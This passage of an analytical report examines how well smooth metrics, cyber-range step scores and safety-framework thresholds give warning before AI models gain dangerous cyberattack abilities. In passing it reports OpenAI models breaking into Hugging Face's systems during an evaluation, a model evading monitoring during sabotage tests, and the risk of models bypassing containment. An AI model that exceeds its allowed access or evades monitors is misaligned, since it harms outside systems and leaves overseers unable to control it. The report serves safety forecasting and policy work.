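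A limit can also lead to a sudden jump when it lifts. Companies can keep discovering better ways to train while they wait, according to both Lorica's account of Anthropic's reply and Stein-Perlman's comment, and they can then put all of those discoveries into the next model. If gw is right about Spud, OpenAI has already produced this pattern by accident, with two flat years on a chart and then a steep fall. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or require a delay before companies use new models.

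### What carries over to other smooth measures

Most of these problems are specific to pretraining loss. Forecasters who measure how often a finished model completes a task, even if that is once in ten thousand attempts, include any gains from reinforcement learning and good tools. So do those who use METR's time horizon. Neither group would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3 on tasks where o3 succeeds more often. Kaplan's table doesn't show that gradual measures in general reveal little about what models can do, since the ECI, which he uses to show what loss misses, is itself a gradual measure.

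The bend in 2026 is a more general warning, because any measure that people extrapolate can speed up, and the others have done so too. When the ECI accelerated by 90 percent in 2024, a gain that forecasters expected to take a year took a little over six months. The time horizon accelerated by 40 percent, so a year's expected gain took about eight and a half months. For OpenAI's loss, a year's expected gain took less than two months. A forecaster using either of the broader measures would have lost some lead time, while one using loss would have lost most of it.

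Loss has the advantage of being available earlier than measures of finished models. A company knows it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning has begun and before there is an agent to test on a cyber range. A sharp fall at that point is a good reason to prepare harder tests and stronger safeguards during the later training. An unchanged loss is a much weaker reason to relax, since loss did not predict the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3.

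## What partial scores showed before AI completed whole cyberattacks

When evaluators run a finished model on a cyber range, they can count the steps it completes in each attempt and record whether it completes the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute has done both on the range The Last Ones with a series of models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. Its results show how much warning the step counts gave before the first complete attack.

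### Counting steps and counting completed attacks

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four zones. According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts built a 32-step attack into it and estimate that a skilled person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. Evaluators run each model several times and average the number of steps it completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives feedback on whether it has finished the whole attack, but not on partial progress.

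Two sets of runs can have the same average but very different success rates. If ten runs of a 32-step attack average 16 steps, all ten may have stopped at step 16, or five may have finished while the other five completed no steps. The success rate is zero in the first case and 50 percent in the second. An average of A steps means that at most A/32 of the runs succeeded, but it doesn't guarantee that any did unless A is above 31.

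### Scores up to the first complete attack

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, averaged about 22 steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed two of its first ten attempts.

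In a later test, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, got about as far as the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and stalled after step 11. From this we can estimate that Opus 4.5 averaged roughly 11 steps.

| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None in 10 runs |
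| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 in 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 22 | 2 in 10 runs |

The averages rise fairly evenly, but progress across individual runs was probably uneven. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged only about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the rise from 16 to 22 came from the three complete attacks. An obstacle partway through may have stopped most runs, with those that got past it having a good chance of finishing, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

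### What a forecaster could have said in February

By February 2026, every model had a success rate of zero, but a forecaster with these partial scores would have known that the best one was getting halfway through the attack and had gained about five steps in three months.

Turning this into a date was much harder. At five steps every three months, gaining the remaining 16 would take nearly ten months, so the average would have reached 32 around the end of 2026. But the average reaches 32 only when every run succeeds, and the first success comes earlier. It came two months after the February data, when the average was 22. Someone who had known to watch for 22 would have predicted about June, which is a good forecast, but nothing in the February data singled out that number.

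The estimated date is too early if we instead assume, as in the earlier 20-step attack, that all steps are equally hard and any failed step ends the run. Under that assumption, an average of 16 out of 32 steps implies about a 95 percent chance of passing each step and a 22 percent chance of completing the attack. Opus 4.6 should then have finished about two of its ten runs. It finished none, which would happen only about 9 percent of the time if the assumption were right. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives a success rate of 46 percent, which is compatible with its three successes in ten runs.

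In February, the same score supported forecasts ranging from "models can already do this" to "the end of the year". The warning lasted two months counting from the release of Opus 4.6, or five counting from Opus 4.5, assuming somebody tested each model as soon as it came out.

Evaluators could have narrowed the range of possible success rates by running the whole attack more often. After ten failures in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, but after 100 failures in 100 runs, it could be only as high as about 3 percent. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, so 100 runs would have cost about $8,500, a small expense for a government institute. Those runs would have measured how often the whole attack succeeds without any assumption about the steps.

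### One hard step

A model's step score depends on where it gets stuck as well as on how many steps it can do. Two models might each be able to do 31 of the 32 steps. If one can't do step 4, it stops after 3 steps. If the other can't do step 31, it stops after 30. Both are one skill short of a complete attack, but their scores make the first look much further from completing it. If developers fix both gaps, the first model's score rises by 29 steps and the second's by 2.

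Progress on the early steps can be misleading. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, about a third of the way through the attack, then stalled while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16. The AI Security Institute cautions that such curves don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. The cause matters for forecasting because a missing skill might arrive with one new model and affect one step, while better planning would help on all of them.

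Tests of separate skills aren't enough to predict whether a model can complete a whole attack either. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrow cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. No model could complete the expert-level narrow tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. From that progress, a forecaster could have seen a year ahead that models were gaining expert skills, but not when one would combine them into a whole attack.

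A model may also get stuck on a different part of an attack than evaluators expect. The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck on the ordinary office-network sections, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

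In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. With so few runs, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more important because no model had completed that range before. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two sets of tests, so a forecaster who tested only new releases would have missed the change.

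People's judgments of difficulty don't reliably predict which steps a model will struggle with. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, includes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of the challenges labeled easy, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63, 30 and 39 percent. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, so the labels did identify the hardest problems, but below that category success rates did not fall steadily as the labeled difficulty rose.

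### The effect of the token budget

Models complete more steps when evaluators let them use more tokens, so a step score is hard to interpret without the token budget. The institute tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with at most 10 million tokens per run, and later models with up to 100 million. A trend line from GPT-4o's final score to Mythos Preview's would exaggerate how fast the models themselves improved, because it would also include the effect of a tenfold larger budget.

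Using the same small budget for every model causes the opposite error, making progress look too slow. It hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. Across several kinds of test, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently.

Three of the five models tested were still improving on The Last Ones as the budget reached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off at a high one. Sonnet 4.5 was probably limited more by ability than by tokens. A model counted as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is about a third of a step on The Last Ones. That threshold is lenient, so some of the three may have had little more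 to gain.

Forecasters can compare whole curves of steps completed against tokens used, which show improvements that a single average at the end of the run would not. If a new model reaches step 16 with 20 million tokens and the previous one needed 100 million, the new model has improved even if both eventually stall at the same step.

### Zero Energy

By May 2026, models had completed both of the institute's ranges, so it needed harder ones. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

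Unlike the older ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find a way through a network that its designers had tried to secure. The lack of a planted route makes the range more realistic, but it also makes partial progress harder to score. Designers can number the steps of a route they planted. Without a known route, they can still mark certain machines as landmarks, but they can't say how many steps remain after each one.

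The results went from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next:

| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60 percent less. Once a model always succeeds, time and cost are better measures of progress.

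The test conditions limit what these results mean for a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the other conditions. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access.

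A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. If getting that foothold is the hardest part of an attack, the error removed the bottleneck from the test. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

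Step scores gave almost no warning of this result. The Last Ones had little room left to measure improvement once a model could finish it in six of ten runs, and Zero Energy wasn't ready. The institute published Sol's failures on the same day as the Astra models' successes, so nobody outside the institute could have used the failures to forecast the successes. Even if Zero Energy had been ready when OpenAI released Sol in July, forecasters would have had little time, because OpenAI was already testing Astra in August.

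Other tests suggest that ability improved less abruptly than the change from "none" to "all" implies. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Irregular found that the average success rate on it rose from 27 percent with Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so Sol could already complete some whole attacks, though not this one.

Zero Energy was run only a few times, so the true change may also have been smaller than the results suggest. If Sol had 12 attempts, its failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 22 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are consistent with one as low as 76 percent. That would be a gain of 2.4 log-odds units, about the same as the rise from 14 to 63 percent on Irregular's easy challenges. The true change was probably larger than that, though the institute cautions, according to Thesis9, that Sol might have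 succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the results can be explained without a change much larger than other tests found.

### Forecasts made beforehand

Before Mythos Preview appeared, the institute did publish a trend in time horizons on cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and had cut that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. A forecaster who thought models needed three more doublings to complete an attack like The Last Ones would have expected a wait of 24 months on the first estimate and 14 on the second.

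Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well, by so much that reliable forecasting became uncertain, according to The Decoder. The February estimate also came from tests that limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit on the range, so it left out much of what the models could do with more tokens.

The institute's expectation for Zero Energy was less precise but also wrong. After the models solved the range on first use, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9 reports that the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. These errors all underestimated the models, and a forecaster who noticed that by the summer had good reason to think they would solve Zero Energy sooner than its designers expected.

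OpenAI came closest to giving advance warning. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". A model can reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests. The institute's results supported the rating at least three months later. But OpenAI based its warning on early tests of Astra itself, so defenders gained time before the model's release but not before the ability appeared.

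## Whether the warning leaves time to act

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level of cyber risk. Whether 27 days is enough depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how long the ability existed before anyone tested for it.

### Adding up the delays

A measure can pass its alarm level the day after a test, and then nobody notices until the next one. Only after that test can people start on the safeguards. A warning is therefore certain to be useful only if:

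lead time > time between tests + response time

Lead time here runs from the moment the measure reaches the alarm level, whether or not anyone is looking. Since it equals the distance from the alarm level to the danger level divided by the rate of progress, the inequality also shows where to put the alarm:

alarm level < danger level − rate of progress × (time between tests + response time)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at a certain cyberattack. Evaluators test every three months, the company needs four months to put safeguards in place, and the log-odds of success rise by 4.6 units a year. Safeguards could therefore arrive up to seven months after the model crosses the warning threshold, and the log-odds rise by 2.7 units in that time. A 10 percent success rate has log-odds of −2.2, so the threshold has to be −4.9, a success rate of about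 0.75 percent. At that rate, evaluators would have only about an even chance of seeing any success in 100 attempts, and would need about 400 attempts for a 95 percent chance.

The company can make this easier by shortening the delays. If it tested monthly and could install safeguards within another month, it could set the alarm at 5 percent, and 60 runs would be enough.

### The margins in safety frameworks

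AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The table covers three of these companies, using Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also includes OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and two earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes in a history of the policy.

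| Framework | When the company tests or reports | Margin below the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Full assessment before a new model's first external release, and again if a later version is materially more capable | Alert thresholds, with no general figure |
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Tests every 3 months | Sixfold increase in scale |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every 6 months | No confident figure |
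| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | No general figure |
| OpenAI Beta, December 2023 | Tests whenever effective compute more than doubles, and monthly internal reports | Forecasts of future risk |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Automated tests before each covered deployment | "Indicative thresholds" and a High level below Critical |

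Google DeepMind comes closest to using the inequality. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its alert thresholds are meant to trigger an alert if a model might reach such a level before the next full assessment. This accounts for the time between tests but not the response time, so an alert could meet the definition and still leave only a day to build the safeguards. The company can make up for this by delaying a release. In April 2026 it also added lower thresholds for some risks, which let it act earlier.

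Anthropic initially set explicit numbers but later dropped them. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't have to rush elicitation. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no way to predict buffers confidently. It considered the risk minimal while "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Smooth progress makes a buffer easier to calculate, but a company still needs one if progress is fast.

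Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the original idea, explains that such rules were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards. The threat of a halt was therefore supposed to shorten the response time.

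Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The company argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, argues that the change broke promises people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* favors honesty about constraints over commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A forecaster can no longer assume that Anthropic will pause development after a warning until the safeguards are ready.

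OpenAI's 2023 framework included an imagined case much like Astra. In it, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach Critical cyber risk within six months, when it finishes training. The company then stops training the model until safeguards are in place. With Astra, the company had no such lead time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests "over the past few days" that led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level.

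The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework replaced the compute trigger with automated tests that suit more frequent releases, backed by slower expert "deep dives". OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, eleven days after the warning, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

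### When progress speeds up

A fixed buffer lasts for less time when models improve faster. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an illustration in which effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows ninefold in a year. If progress doubled, a year would bring two years' worth, or 81-fold growth. These figures can be used to work out how long the old sixfold buffer would last:

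| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to use up a sixfold buffer | Time left for safeguards if tests are 3 months apart | Time left if tests are 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | None |

The last two columns assume the worst case, in which a model enters the buffer just after a test. If tests are six months apart and the rate of progress doubles, the model could reach the danger level a month before the next test.

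In the cyberattack example, doubling the pace cuts the lead time from seven months to three and a half. The safeguards take four months, so they would be late even if evaluators tested the model on the day it reached the alarm level. To restore the margin, evaluators would have to lower the alarm level from 0.75 to 0.05 percent, and they would then need about 5,800 runs instead of 400 to be 95 percent sure of seeing a success. An alarm on pretraining loss would have lost even more of its lead time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026.

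Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is too small. This is the right remedy, but it works only once somebody has noticed that progress has sped up, which takes at least a few measurements.

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger threshold in itself if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is at that threshold, but its uncertainty range is too wide to settle whether the company has crossed it. If the pace doubles, any buffer designed for the old pace will last half as long, and this will have been true for a while before the doubling is certain.

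### Models in use before release

A company can delay a model's release until its safeguards are ready, so it controls when outsiders can start misusing the model. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Delaying release doesn't reduce risks that begin when the model first runs inside the company, such as an escape, and a test just before release comes too late for those risks.

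The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases. It also requires protection for the model's parameters and, for risks from misalignment and automated research, safeguards on high-risk internal use. Anthropic's 30 days start when the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, not when the model gains the ability. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but it can have them in place on time only if it anticipates that a model will reach that level.

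Events at OpenAI show that a response can take weeks. Some weeks before the Astra warning, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while staff strengthened research environments and extended monitoring. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. A large training run for future versions restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

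The response took weeks even though OpenAI had already begun preparing. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first deployed a model it treated as High, and had begun securing its research systems after the break-in. A company starting from nothing would probably need longer. Acting at the lower level shortened the response at the higher one, which is a good argument for having more than one threshold.

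OpenAI has since started running some of its tests earlier. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models must pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. This prevents staff from using a model widely for a long time before its first test, though the model has already run during training by the time it is tested.

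Stopping a model that is already misbehaving takes much less time than building safeguards. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaced concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction and automatically halted work if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet. These systems reduce the need for a long lead time as long as the monitors work. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring during sabotage tasks when instructed to do so.

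### Several thresholds in one generation

An alarm level can give advance warning only if evaluators test a model that is above it but still below the danger level. In the earlier example, the two levels are 2.7 log-odds units apart, so a new model that improves by more than that between tests can go from below the alarm level to above the danger level. On the Zero Energy range, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was probably larger than 2.4 units, so a 2.7-unit gap might not have provided any advance warning.

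Testing during training divides the jump between models into smaller steps. Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one would have been tested three times during training, at two, four and eight times the last model's effective compute. This helps only if abilities improve during the run and evaluators can elicit them from an unfinished model.

If one generation of models passes several thresholds at once, the response can take longer. Suppose the safeguards against cyberattacks, biological misuse and escape take three months each. Three teams could finish them in three months, but a single team would need nine. If a company with one team has only checked that each warning comes three months ahead, its last safeguard could be six months late.

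One ability can also make the others harder to guard against. OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass containment and monitoring, making it harder for the company to track every other risk. Anthropic makes a similar point about automated AI research, which could speed up progress towards all the other thresholds. Bypassed monitoring would make the tests less trustworthy, and faster research would shorten every lead time, so margins set separately for each ability are too small if these abilities arrive first.

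### False alarms and missed warnings

A low alarm level gives more time but goes off more often when no danger is near. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed warning, and p the chance that the dangerous ability will arrive before safeguards are ready if the company waits. Acting is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning and a false alarm are equally harmful, the company should act when p is above 50 percent. If a missed warning is 100 times as harmful, the company should act when p is above about 1 percent.

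The same trade-off determines the best alarm level. In this invented example, a dangerous ability appears in 30 of 100 model generations. The last three columns give the weighted total of both kinds of error, with each false alarm counted as 1.

| Success rate that sets off the alarm | False alarms | Missed or late warnings | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
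|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 1 | 41 | 45 | **140** |
| 1% | 20 | 4 | 24 | **40** | 420 |
| 10% | 5 | 12 | **17** | 65 | 1,205 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 | 29 | 141 | 2,801 |

The best alarm level falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent as the loss from a miss grows. Waiting until models complete the task half the time is never best in this example, and it does very badly when the loss from a miss is 100. For an irreversible harm, the best level may be too low for evaluators to measure. In that case, the company should keep the safeguards on permanently instead of waiting for an alarm.

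One sign of Critical self-improvement in OpenAI's framework would take months to confirm. AI must speed up research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, "sustainably for several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have about three more generations of models before it could confirm the sign. The framework calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman AI researcher.

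Responding to a false alarm is also expensive and disruptive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, and it reports that its new security controls have brought great cost and delay to its research. It also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. The Astra alarm was correct, but a false one could have caused nearly as much expense and disruption.

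Companies can make a low alarm less disruptive by responding in stages. The alarm might lead only to more thorough tests, while a pause would require stronger evidence. OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives allow for this. In August, OpenAI also tightened controls on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, 25 days before announcing that it had.

After a few false alarms, people have a reasonable argument for raising the alert threshold, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to accept it. Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold after an alarm if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the danger level. Raising the threshold is sensible if the measure reacted too early, but it also shortens the warning. In the cyberattack example, raising it from 0.75 to 5 percent would cut the lead time from seven months to two. *Google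 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic faced an ambiguous result of this kind with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Because of this promise, the company had less to gain from dismissing a warning sign.

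A company bears most of the loss from its own false alarms, through delays and lost ground to competitors, while other people bear much of the loss from a missed warning. If the company counts only 5 of the 100 units of loss that the table assigns to a miss, it will choose the 1 percent alarm, which raises the total loss to everyone from 140 to 420. Competition can push the alarm level higher still, because a delay hurts a company more when its rivals don't stop. All three companies' frameworks allow them to consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection is enough.
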